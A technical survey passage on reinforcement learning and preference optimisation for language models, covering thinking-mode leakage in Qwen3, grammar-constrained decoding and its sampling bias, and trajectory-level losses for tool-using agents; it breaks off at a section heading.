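Some models have two modes that differ only in the template. In Qwen3, a family of open models, thinking mode lets the model reason between thinking tags before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the template inserts an empty thinking block, and the model answers immediately, with a shorter reply. Developers often train such models in non-thinking mode with a reward for correct answers, and report that reasoning improves.

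Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that much of this gain comes from the thinking mode, which the template is meant to switch off. They trained three Qwen3 models with GRPO on maths problems in the non-thinking mode. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. They then tested the models in the same mode on 90 problems from AIME, a difficult competition for school students.

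| | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response, before and after | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response, before and after | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Think win rate after training | 84% | 86% | 94% |

Reflection words are expressions such as "wait" or "let me check". To calculate the think win rate, the original model scores each response by comparing its log-probability per token under the thinking template with that under the non-thinking template. The win rate is how often a response from the trained model scores as more like thinking than a non-thinking response from the original model, so it starts at 50%.

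The largest model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%. The original model already reached 74% in its thinking mode, with responses of 16,000 tokens or more.

A model could become more reflective without drawing on its old thinking mode, so Zhu and colleagues also intervened on the trained model's activations. Using only the original model, they identified eight directions per layer that separate the two modes. While the trained model was writing, they replaced its activations along those directions with the original model's. This removed 75% of the gain in accuracy, which fell from 41% to 24%, close to the original model's 19%. Replacing the eight directions along which activations vary most removed 22% of the gain, and replacing random directions removed none. These percentages are rough because they come from two responses to each of 90 problems, but the difference between the interventions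 is large.

Another test multiplied the weight changes from training by a constant. At three times the learned change, the model wrote a closing thinking tag in 51% of its responses, although it had never opened a thinking block. Accuracy came close to that of the thinking mode at some settings but never exceeded it.

The cause appears to be which responses earn the reward. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones already resembled thinking slightly more than the wrong ones. A single GRPO step on such samples moved the model's activations towards the thinking mode, but the same step with the advantages shuffled within each group did not.

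The template supplied the empty block, so none of this training broke the format, and a format reward that checks for tags would have given every response full marks. A length penalty or a tighter token limit would counter the drift more directly. Zhu and colleagues did not test either, but their intervention suggests either would remove much of the accuracy gain. A developer who needs the non-thinking mode to stay short and cheap to run has to include length in the reward and track it alongside accuracy during training.

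## Restricting which tokens can be sampled

Grammar-constrained decoding prevents the model from breaking the required form by blocking, at each step, every token that could not lead to a valid output. With prompts, filters and format rewards, the model can still break the form. A grammar here is a set of rules that defines which strings are valid, such as all JSON objects with certain fields or all well-formed queries in a database language.

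*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. An incremental parser reads the text so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The sampling program sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

π_masked(token | text so far) = π(token | text so far) / M for an allowed token, and 0 for any other

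M = sum of π(token | text so far) over the allowed tokens

Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no", and the model gives these words probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01. Their total, M, is 0.04, and dividing by it gives masked probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Masking works with any language model that writes token by token, as long as the developer can access all the token probabilities at each step.

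### How masking distorts the samples

A developer would usually like to sample from the model's own distribution over complete responses, limited to the valid ones:

π_valid(y | x) = π(y | x) / ( sum of π over all valid responses ) for a valid y, and 0 for any other

This distribution keeps the valid responses in the proportions the model gives them. Masking changes these proportions because the parser checks only whether a token can lead to a valid response, not how likely the model is to write one after that token.

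Suppose a model starts with token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1. Each token has one valid continuation, which has probability 0.01 after A and 0.8 after B.

| | Response through A | Response through B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the plain model | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| Share of samples with masking | 90% | 10% |
| Share under π_valid | about 10% | about 90% |

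Both first tokens are allowed, so masking doesn't change their probabilities, and the sampler picks A nine times out of ten. The parser then forces the sampler to complete a response to which the model assigns very low probability.

*Attention Meets Reachability* gives the exact correction. Let h be the probability that the model, writing freely from a given point, ends with a valid output. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves from Bayes' rule that

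π_valid(token | text so far) = π(token | text so far) · h(text so far + token) / h(text so far)

In the example, h is 0.089 at the start, 0.01 after A and 0.8 after B, so the formula gives A a probability of 0.9 × 0.01/0.089, or about 0.10. *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) points out that masking amounts to replacing h with 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing the true h would mean summing over every possible continuation, and there are far too many.

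Park and colleagues show the effect in Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that accepts only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings starting with 1, and the rate fell to 30%. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and after a 0 the only valid string was 00000, which breaks the instruction. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) applies the same grammar to a model that gives all binary strings equal probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should appear 1 time in 17, but with masking 00000 appears half the time.

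Rejection sampling avoids the distortion. The developer lets the model write freely and discards invalid responses. This takes about 11 attempts per valid response in the example with A and B, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that the number has no guaranteed limit. Park and colleagues propose a compromise that records how much probability the parser blocked in each sample and uses this to improve the estimates of h for later samples. Repeated sampling from one prompt then converges to π_valid. During training, however, h changes whenever the model does, so the estimates would go out of date.

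### Using masked samples in training

The log-probabilities in a training loss normally come from the plain model π. With masking, the samples come from π_masked, so they are off-policy even if the sampler has the latest weights.

This mismatch especially affects PPO and GRPO, because they compare each token's current probability with the one recorded during sampling. If the allowed tokens at some position share 10% of the model's probability, the sampler records a rescaled value ten times the original, so the ratio of current to recorded probability starts at 0.1 before the model has changed. With a clipping limit of 0.2, that token contributes no gradient if the response was bad, and a tenth of the intended gradient if it was good.

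One remedy is to apply the same mask when computing the loss. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open-weight model, does this for top-p and top-k sampling, which also exclude tokens. The trainer stores the masks used in sampling and applies them to the policy being trained, because the mismatch would otherwise destabilize training. *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026) applies the same remedy to a model that chooses a conversational strategy from a list of permitted labels and then writes an utterance freely. The old and new probabilities of the strategy are computed over only the permitted labels, and those of the utterance over the whole vocabulary.

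Masked scoring optimises the average reward of the masked policy, which is the right target if the deployed model will use the same mask. It requires storing or recomputing a mask for every token. The model also learns nothing at positions where the grammar allows only one token, since the masked probability there is always 1 and the gradient is zero. The model may not become more likely to write valid output without the mask, so the mask is still needed at deployment.

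Unmasked scoring needs no change to the trainer, and forced tokens do receive a gradient. But the update no longer follows the gradient of expected reward for either the plain or the masked policy. The proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged also fails, because it assumes the samples come from π. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, every sampled response gains probability, which pushes the model towards valid output in general. Subtracting the group's mean reward removes that push. DPO can use masked samples without formal difficulty, but in the example nine out of ten responses would come through A.

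Importance weights can correct the proportions. Each response's weight is its plain probability divided by its masked probability, which equals the product of the M values at each step. Here that is 0.01 for the response through A and 0.8 for the one through B. Among ten samples, about nine would come through A, with a total weight of 0.09, and one through B, with a weight of 0.8, so a single response would supply 90% of the total weight. The imbalance tends to grow with response length.

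The remaining option is to leave sampling unrestricted and penalise invalid output. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to choose chess moves this way. The prompt lists the allowed moves, and an answer that is malformed or not on the list gets a fixed penalty. Every sample comes from the policy given that prompt, so GRPO needs no correction. However, invalid samples use up compute, and the finished model can still give invalid answers.

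Zhang and colleagues also use the list to widen the search. If no sample in a group contains the move a chess engine rates best, they remove the moves already tried from the list and sample again, until the best move appears or they reach the maximum number of rounds. Each round has its own prompt and forms its own GRPO group. In their experiments, this improved puzzle solving and play in full games over strong baselines.

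### GrammarRL

*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) applies a grammar during sampling but not during scoring. The method is for tasks with a strict output format and no reference answers to train on. One of the paper's test sentences shows why masking disallowed tokens is not enough on its own. THE was the model's most likely token, with a probability of 0.82. But the grammar allowed only terms from a fixed vocabulary, so the model had to continue to THEREFORE-DESC through tokens with probabilities near zero.

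For each input, the policy samples three responses under the grammar. Beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and extends the most probable ones, adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the starting model then scores each response with two rewards:

- The direct reward is the average log-probability per token of the response given the input.
- The reverse reward is the average log-probability per token of the input given the response, which is higher if the response preserves more of the information in the input.

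The program divides each of the two rewards by its typical spread within a group, then averages the results. It uses a leave-one-out (RLOO) update with unmasked log-probabilities throughout.

The earlier example shows why the direct reward must use unmasked probabilities. If each continuation is a single token, the response through A has an average log-probability of log(0.009)/2, or −2.36, and the one through B has log(0.08)/2, or −1.26. In a group with one response of each kind, the leave-one-out coefficients are −1.09 for A and +1.09 for B, so the policy learns to avoid A. With masked probabilities, A would score higher than B, because the forced continuation would count as certain.

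Both rewards are computed entirely from the starting model's own likelihoods, without human preferences, a reward model or reference answers. The method can therefore bring out knowledge of a task that the model already has, but it cannot correct errors that are also reflected in those likelihoods.

Tuccio and colleagues tested it with Llama models of three sizes on three tasks. The models translated English into glosses, a written notation for sign language, using a vocabulary of 16,120 terms; placed scientific abstracts in a two-level hierarchy of subjects; and extracted names of people, organisations and places into a JSON object. Each cell in the table gives the scores before and after training when the model always picks the most probable allowed token. The score in brackets is for the untrained model with beam search. Glosses are scored with BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences,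 and the other two tasks with F1, which combines precision and recall. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 34.2 → 57.0 (39.0) | 62.8 → 68.6 (66.3) | 61.1 → 75.4 (63.2) |
| Abstracts | 38.4 → 39.4 (38.5) | 44.2 → 49.2 (45.7) | 47.8 → 56.0 (51.2) |
| Names | 43.5 → 57.8 (59.0) | 68.1 → 81.2 (81.9) | 75.2 → 78.7 (85.7) |

The average gain is 9.8 points. But for names, beam search on the untrained model did better than GrammarRL at every model size, by 7 points at the largest. Beam search takes more computation each time the model is used, while GrammarRL needs extra training only once for each grammar. With the smallest model, Tuccio and colleagues also compared GrammarRL with methods that generate ten samples per input and correct for the masking. GrammarRL scored much higher on glosses and about the same as the best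 of them on names, but lower on abstracts (40.0 against 44.2).

Each reward used alone led to a different shortcut. With only the direct reward, the smallest model left empty 23.7% of the name fields that should have been filled, compared with 8.6% before training. An empty field is always valid and usually has a high probability. With only the reverse reward, 2.1% were empty, but F1 was lower, at 54.8 against 59.7, probably because the model filled fields with wrong names. Combining the two, with a quarter of the weight on the reverse reward, gave an F1 of 62.5.

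The equal mixture of the direct and reverse rewards was the only version that beat the untrained model in all nine settings, but one reward alone scored higher than the mixture in four. For the largest model, the direct reward alone scored 86.1 on names, against 78.7 for the mixture. The reverse reward alone scored 59.7, well below the untrained model. The best weighting varies by task, and finding it requires some labelled examples, which the method is meant to avoid using.

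Raising the number of samples from three to nine mattered less, changing scores by at most 1.9 points. Widening the beam from 3 to 10 during training lowered the gloss score from 57.0 to 47.0.

These ablations leave the scoring question open, because no run used masked probabilities in the loss. Tuccio and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so the reported variation comes from the choice of test examples, not from training. A developer copying the loss should check the penalty for moving away from the reference model. As written, it adds the same −0.02 to the coefficient of every response, however far the policy has moved, so it does little to keep the policy close to the reference model.

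### Steering reasoning towards required phrases

A constraint can also help a model explore. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) introduces Ctrl-R, which makes sampled reasoning contain phrases associated with useful habits, such as "working backwards", "try a small example" or "let me go back". A small model may almost never write some of these phrases on its own, and training cannot reinforce phrases that are missing from the samples.

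A hard mask would be no use for this, since nearly any text can still end up containing the phrase. Ctrl-R instead approximates the correction with h. Before training, a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical model of text that allows such sums, learns to imitate the language model. At each step it estimates the probability γ that the required phrase will still appear, and the sampler draws from

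μ(token | text so far) ∝ π_old(token | text so far) · γ(text so far + token)

Once the phrase has appeared, γ is the same for every token and the sampler goes back to the ordinary policy.

The sampler's probabilities are known exactly, so the importance weight of a trajectory, w = π_old(trajectory)/μ(trajectory), can be computed exactly. Ctrl-R multiplies the trajectory's loss by w raised to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). The main experiments used 0.2, which turns a weight of 0.001 into about 0.25 and a weight of one ten-millionth into about 0.04.

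The experiments continued training two Qwen3 models that had already had 960 steps of reinforcement learning on maths. The table gives the smaller, 1.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 32.58% |
| Extra reward for the phrases in correct answers | 32.88% |
| Ctrl-R, no correction (power 0) | 31.79% |
| Ctrl-R, partial correction (power 0.2) | 33.85% |
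| Ctrl-R, full correction (power 1) | 32.46% |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, partial correction raised the average from 54.89% to 56.27%. The full correction, the one theory supports, gained nothing. A look at the trajectories suggests why. Those with weights below about one millionth were often broken text into which the sampler had forced a phrase, and without a correction they had as much influence as any other. The full correction gave nearly all the influence to trajectories the policy might have written anyway. The partial correction left some for those in between, where the phrase was unusual but made sense.

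The gains are small, and the reported scores come from the best checkpoints, which favours lucky fluctuations. The comparison with the extra reward is still useful. That reward could act only when the model produced the phrase on its own, so rare habits such as working backwards stayed rare. A warning against overthinking, which was easy to add to any answer, became much more frequent but didn't improve accuracy.

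### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

A strict schema also causes a problem for pairwise losses, because two valid responses to the same input can be nearly identical. *TAB-PO* (Fodeh, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that extract records from clinical messages and scientific papers as JSON. The chosen response is the annotated answer, and the rejected one is a schema-valid copy with a small error, such as a wrong label, a missing record or a link to the wrong item. About 60% of the pairs are based on mistakes the fine-tuned model made on validation data, and the rest on ambiguities that experts identified. The training is offline, but two samples drawn under the same grammar can be just as similar.

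Fodeh and colleagues identify two weaknesses of DPO on such pairs. First, part of the update goes to brackets, field names and other tokens that do not determine whether the answer is right. Second, the correct label can become less probable even as the margin widens, as in other DPO training. The first weakness applies only once the responses diverge, because before then both contain the same tokens in the same context and their gradients cancel exactly.

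TAB-PO adds a second term to the DPO loss:

loss = DPO loss + λ · average of −log π(token) over the chosen response's tokens with probability below τ

With τ at 0.5, for example, a correct label with a probability of 0.3 would add to the loss, but a bracket with a probability of 0.99 would not. The program selects tokens to which the model assigns a low probability, so it doesn't need a list of the tokens that define the schema. In diagnostic runs, the selected tokens were mostly the ones that determine labels, links and quoted passages.

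Across six Llama and Qwen models, TAB-PO improved on supervised fine-tuning by an average of 3.8 F1 points on the clinical data and 5.8 on the scientific data. It beat the best of six other DPO variants in 39 of 42 comparisons. On the main clinical labels, plain DPO raised the score of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.25 points and TAB-PO raised it by 3.89. The added term trains the model to imitate annotated answers, so part of the gain may come from further supervised training on difficult tokens. If the chosen response were one of the model's own samples, the term would reinforce the model's uncertain guesses, and the judge would have to be reliable on individual labels.

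### A validator as reward or a constraint on sampling

A schema validator is a program that checks a finished output against a schema. Developers can use its result as a reward instead of enforcing the schema during sampling. Schema reinforcement learning, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this with a detailed validator for JSON, so the model learns to produce the required structure by itself.

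Which of the two approaches suits a model depends on how often its samples are already valid. Tuccio and colleagues argue that contrasting valid with invalid responses gives a weak signal when most samples are invalid. At a validity rate of 2%, for example, a group of eight contains at least one valid response only 15% of the time. Partial credit helps, but a field that accepts only one of several thousand terms may still be too hard to fill correctly by chance. Masking makes responses valid from the first sample, so the validator gives them all the same score. That score cancels out when the responses are compared, and the signal has to come from a judge of the content.

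A validator reward makes more sense when the model already gets the form right fairly often, or when the product will run on a system that cannot mask tokens. It is also the practical choice for rules that a parser cannot check during generation, such as whether the items on an invoice add up to the total or whether a program passes its tests. The samples remain on-policy, so the usual losses apply without correction.

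Masking suits closed vocabularies and formats that software must always be able to read, provided the mask is also applied when the model is deployed. It can be limited to the part of the output that needs it, as in the dialogue method that applies it to the strategy label but not the utterance. Likewise, a long chain of reasoning before a JSON answer can stay unmasked, which limits the distortion to the answer.

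Neither method checks the meaning of an output. The empty name fields in GrammarRL satisfied the grammar, and a validator would reward them too unless the schema required some content. A developer using either method should score the content separately and track how often fields are empty or filled with a generic value.

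## Trajectories with several steps and tool calls

A grammar can guarantee that a tool call is well formed, but not that it is worth making. An agent, a language model that uses tools, may make dozens of calls before finishing a task. In each turn, the model writes reasoning and a call, which together form an action. A program runs the call and appends the result, called an observation, to the text, and the model continues from there.

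The model writes only part of its own trajectory. Trajectory lengths also vary far more than the lengths of single answers. For one web-research agent, training trajectories ranged from about 8,000 to 131,000 tokens. If the only label is whether the task succeeded, that label has to cover every decision in the trajectory.

### Leaving tool results out of the loss

The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of factors from two sources, the policy π and the environment E:

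P(trajectory | task) = π(action 1 | task) · E(observation 1 | action 1) · π(action 2 | task, action 1, observation 1) · …

The environment's factors do not depend on the model's parameters, so they have no gradient. In DPO they also appear in the same form under the policy and the reference model, and they cancel in the ratio. What remains is a sum over actions:

log-ratio(trajectory) = sum over actions of log[ π(action | all text before it) / π_ref(action | all text before it) ]

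trajectory-level DPO loss = −log σ( β · log-ratio(chosen) − β · log-ratio(rejected) )

However, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its context, including the tokens of a search result. A program that sums over the whole text therefore uses the model's guesses in place of E. *ReToolSQL* (2026), on an agent that queries databases, notes that training would then reward the policy for memorising the rows a query returns. The remedy is a mask that is 1 for tokens the policy wrote and 0 for observations. Observation tokens then count in neither the loss nor the importance ratio, but they stay in the context because later actions depend on them. *Search-R1* (2025) compared training with and without the mask on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The masked runs were more stable and consistently scored higher.

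Mistakes in the mask are easy to make and produce no error message. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends building the mask segment by segment as the trajectory grows, and stopping the program if the mask has the wrong length, contains values other than 0 and 1, or excludes every token. A mask shifted by a few tokens would pass all these checks, so the unmasked text is also worth printing and reading.

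The loss mask should depend on whether the model generated a token, not on the token's label in the template. In some reasoning formats the model writes its own "observations", which are ordinary model output and belong in the loss.

*MRC-MMAgent* (2026) shows that masking tokens the model itself wrote changes the objective, rather than only reducing noise, unless the gradients of the removed tokens are uncorrelated with the trajectory's advantage. For example, in one test in *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026), training kept all the feedback that made tokens more probable and removed all the feedback that made them less probable. After 20 updates, 7,531 of 8,573 syntactically valid tool calls on a customer-service benchmark named tools that did not exist.

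### Which tokens count in each design

Suppose an agent has to find the birth year of a bridge's architect. In the successful trajectory, it searches for the bridge, searches for the architect and gives the right year. In the failed one, it searches for the bridge, repeats the search with different wording, looks up the bridge's opening date and gives that year.

A developer can compare the two full trajectories, compare only selected turns from each, or compare two actions that follow the same prefix. In the table, + marks tokens whose probability the loss pushes up, − marks tokens whose probability it pushes down, and 0 marks tokens outside the loss. The middle column keeps two turns from each trajectory, selected by a rule described below.

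| Text | Whole trajectories | Trimmed to two turns | Branch after the first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and all search results | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success: search for the bridge | + | 0 | 0 |
| Success: search for the architect | + | + | + |
| Success: right year | + | + | 0 |
| Failure: search for the bridge | − | − | 0 |
| Failure: search for the bridge again | − | − | − |
| Failure: search for the opening date | − | 0 | 0 |
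| Failure: wrong year | − | 0 | 0 |

When preference training compares whole trajectories, opening searches with identical wording cancel out in the loss, as the shared opening of two JSON answers does. If the wording differs slightly, the loss makes one sensible search more likely and the other less likely. Reasonable later actions in the failed trajectory also become less likely.

### Whole trajectories

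*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), an early use of the trajectory-level loss. A Llama-2-7B model first learns to imitate expert trajectories. It then attempts each training task once, and a program pairs its attempt with the expert's. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the chosen one, and pairs in which both succeed are dropped. In most of the remaining pairs, the expert's trajectory is chosen and the model's own is rejected. After DPO on these pairs, the updated model becomes the new reference model and can explore again.

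The table gives average rewards, out of 100, in simulations of a web shop, a science laboratory and a household (ALFWorld). "New" marks kinds of test tasks that did not appear in training. Rejection sampling here means training the model further to imitate its own successes.

| Method | Shop | Laboratory | Laboratory, new | Household | Household, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
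| Rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The largest gain over imitation, 12 points, came on new laboratory tasks. Rejection sampling trains only on successes and gained little on those tasks, which suggests that the failures were informative. Song and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse on the household tasks to unstable optimisation with only a pass-or-fail reward at the end. That result is weak evidence about online training today, because group-relative methods have since become the usual choice for agents.

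In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied trajectory-level DPO to a research agent that answers hard questions by searching the web. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories from stronger models, then had the fine-tuned model attempt each task several times. A language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts at a task with each of the two worst, and kept the roughly 21,000 pairs whose scores differed. The fine-tuned model, which produced every attempt, also served as the frozen reference. This is one-shot training on the model's own samples, as defined earlier.

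The table compares the model before and after DPO with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuned only | After DPO | WebExplorer-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
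| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

DPO raised scores on every benchmark, by 1.0 to 3.9 points, but most of the agent's ability came from fine-tuning. The agent trained online still scores higher on three of the six benchmarks, including both versions of BrowseComp, which require long searches. The two agents learned from different data, so the table does not isolate the effect of online training.

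Two settings are worth checking before repeating the recipe. DPO used sequences of at most 48,000 tokens, compared with 128,000 in fine-tuning, so longer trajectories had to be cut short or left out. One pass over 21,000 pairs in batches of 512 takes about 41 updates, but Zhou and colleagues report choosing the model after 200.

### Labels for individual steps

To judge more than the final answer, Jiao, Qin and colleagues (2024) rated the steps of a solution in *Learning Planning-based Reasoning via Trajectories Collection and Process Reward Synthesizing*. They had the model continue from a given step several times and counted the correct answers. Dou and colleagues later rated plans in much the same way.

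Doing this for every step would be slow and noisy, so they trained a reward model to predict the counts. For each step of a new solution, the model estimates the chance that enough completions would succeed, and the solution's score is the product of these chances. Steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 give a score of 0.73, and lowering the last rating to 0.5 reduces it to 0.41. Multiplying also tends to favour shorter solutions. The scores can be used to form pairs in which both solutions are correct but one is better reasoned, which is impossible with outcome labels alone, though the loss still covers the whole trajectory.

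On LogiQA-v2, a test of logical reasoning, a Llama-2-7B model scored 45.5% after fine-tuning, 53.1% after DPO on outcome pairs and 55.5% when extra pairs based on step ratings were added. A second round of training on newly sampled data raised the two DPO scores to 56.7% and 57.3%. Most of the gain came from the ordinary outcome pairs, and the advantage of step ratings shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6 after the second round.

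The loss can also compare individual steps. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) sample four new rollouts per question from a 7-billion-parameter agent and take the best and the worst. A program then matches turns from the two trajectories that have similar actions, tools and memory contents, while preserving their order. Each matched pair gets its own DPO term. A final version gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks incorrectly.

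| Training | Bamboogle | GAIA | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory-level DPO | 61.6% | 21.3% | 30.0% |
| With matched turns | 76.0% | 36.2% | 43.3% |
| With matched turns and extra weight on hard pairs | 81.6% | 41.7% | 50.0% |
| Flow-GRPO | 69.6% | 33.1% | 40.0% |

Flow-GRPO, a group-relative method for the same agent, clearly beat trajectory-level DPO, so fresh samples alone did not make up for the coarse label. The gains from matched turns are large on the search tasks, but on AIME the last increase, from 43.3% to 50.0%, is two more problems solved out of 30.

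The matching assumes that a turn in the better trajectory is better than its counterpart, which need not be true. Truong and colleagues rank rollouts by a score that gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts up to 0.05 each for tool calls and turns. If all four rollouts are wrong, the shortest tends to rank highest, so the agent learns to give up sooner unless the program drops such groups.

### Trajectories with different structures

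Two trajectories can both succeed but contain different steps. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization*, study phone agents for two kinds of user. One puts privacy first and wants the agent to refuse permissions and log out afterwards, while the other wants the task done quickly. Human role-players recorded both versions of 151 tasks, so these pairs are not the model's own samples.

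Their method, TIPO, compares the trajectories step by step. Where one version has an extra step, such as logging out, the program inserts a "no action" placeholder in the other. Each aligned position t then has an ordinary DPO margin z, and the loss is

TIPO loss = −log σ( gate(t) · weight(t) · z(t) )

The weight ranges from 0 to 1 and increases with the difference between the two steps in a score for privacy-related behaviour, so tapping the same button in both versions has a weight of 0. The gate is 0 if the chosen step is a placeholder and 1 otherwise. When the gate is 0, the loss is constant, so the model never learns to produce placeholders. This also makes the training asymmetric. The loss promotes logging out when the privacy-first version is chosen, but when the quick version is chosen, the same position has no gradient, so the loss does not discourage logging out there.

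This did not cause problems in the tests. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the score for unwanted protective actions on behalf of quick users was 46.67 under plain DPO and 15.71 under TIPO. The combined score for following the user's preference was 36.86 after fine-tuning, 31.94 after DPO and 46.22 after TIPO, compared with 38.93 for weighting alone and 35.52 for the gate alone. The share of correct steps was nearly the same for DPO (65.3%) and TIPO (65.6%).

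TIPO produced clearly different trajectories for the two users in 66.67% of test tasks, against 59.26% for DPO. These figures fit a test set of 27 tasks, so the difference would be only two tasks.

### Trimmed pairs

Long trajectories contain many routine turns, and training on them takes computation. In *When and What to Teach*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) keep only a few turns from each trajectory in a preference pair. Their student is a 3-billion-parameter web agent that receives tasks one at a time. When it fails, the training program may call a teacher, GPT-4o, to attempt the same task. If the teacher succeeds, the program pairs its trajectory with the student's failed one for a single update. To limit teacher calls, the program first checks how often the teacher has succeeded on similar tasks.

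The program selects turns using the student's log-probabilities. From the teacher's trajectory it keeps the three or four turns to which the student assigns the lowest probability, since the student has most to learn from them. From the failed trajectory it keeps the turns to which the student assigns the highest probability, since the student is most prone to repeat them. In one task, the agent had to use an autocomplete box to enter a word that begins with "Gua" and ends with "uam". The program kept the turns in which the teacher opened the suggestions and changed "Guam" to "Guaguam", and dropped the final click on the submit button, which the student could already do.

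| Setting | Tasks solved, full → trimmed | Training compute (PFLOPs) | Teacher calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB, DPO | 37.5 → 40.5 of 125 | 16.7 → 8.5 | 87 → 65 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 → 40.5 of 125 | 10.9 → 5.9 | 76.5 → 63.5 |
| TimeWarp, DPO | 41 → 39 of 150 | 60.3 → 20.4 | 105 → 76.5 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 → 46 of 150 | 38.0 → 19.9 | 97.5 → 77 |

Together, the two measures cut teacher calls by an average of 22.6% and training compute by 52.1%. Trimming hardly changed the number of tasks solved with DPO, but with SimPO, the better loss here, the model solved four fewer tasks on each benchmark. Most of the compute saving on MiniWoB came from trimming the failed trajectories, which alone cut compute by 36%. Trimming only the teacher's trajectories, which averaged about three turns, cut it by 8%. Imitating the teacher without using the failed trajectories did not help on MiniWoB, where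 the model solved 30 tasks before training and 29 after.

The rule for failed trajectories can discourage good habits, because these are among the turns a student finds most likely. In the bridge example, suppose the first search is the most likely turn in both trajectories. The rule then drops it from the successful trajectory and keeps it in the failed one, as in the table of tokens. Training therefore discourages a sensible first step, whose effect would have cancelled out if both trajectories had been kept whole. A developer could avoid this by removing the turns that both trajectories share before selecting from the rest.

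### Branches from a shared prefix

Comparing two actions from the same state removes the alignment problem. The loss includes only those two actions, and the rest of each rollout is used to label them. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) build pairs this way in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, and also try to keep the model from converging on a single route when several work.

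Their program takes a successful trajectory, picks decision points at different depths and restores the environment to each of them. A 122-billion-parameter expert model then proposes other actions from each restored state and continues each one to the end. Some of these branches succeed and others fail. Separately sampled rollouts tend to diverge early, with 79.3% of pairs doing so in the first fifth of the trajectory. With restored states, 56.4% of pairs diverged in the second half.

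A successful branch against a failed one gives the ordinary DPO loss. For two successful branches, the loss has a target ratio instead of a winner:

target odds = (odds under the reference model)^α

The main experiments used α = 0.5. If the reference model is four times as likely to produce one successful route as another, the target ratio is 2 to 1, and the gradient vanishes once the policy reaches it. The target would be 1 to 1 with α = 0 and would stay at 4 to 1 with α = 1.

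Ko and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model in a simulated shop and two puzzle environments, BabyAI and BabaIsAI. They measured success and coverage, which is the number of distinct successful routes divided by the number of rollouts.

| Model | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reference (fine-tuned) | 66% | 0.36 |
| DPO on the same branches | 68% | 0.31 |
| Direct Diversity Optimization | 76% | 0.40 |

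DPO raised success slightly but narrowed the range of routes. Sampling from the DPO model at a temperature of 1.5 brought coverage back to 0.39, with a success rate of 67%. The wider range also helped the model trained for diversity recover from a changed action. When the experimenters replaced one action in a successful BabyAI trajectory, it still finished the task 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the DPO model.

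Much of the benefit came from the branches. On BabaIsAI, plain DPO reached 78% with pairs from separate rollouts and 94% with branches. Using the new loss with branches raised the result to 99%.

The expert wrote the alternative actions and also finished the rollouts, so a branch counts as "successful" if the expert succeeds from it, even though the small model might take the same action and then fail. Sampling the branches and their continuations from the policy itself, as Jiao and colleagues did, would avoid this but produce more failures. Both methods need an environment that can return to an earlier state. This is trivial for a chain of reasoning, which is only text, and feasible for a game or a copy of a database, but impossible after an irreversible action such as sending an email.

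### Malformed calls and over-long trajectories in Salesforce Koa

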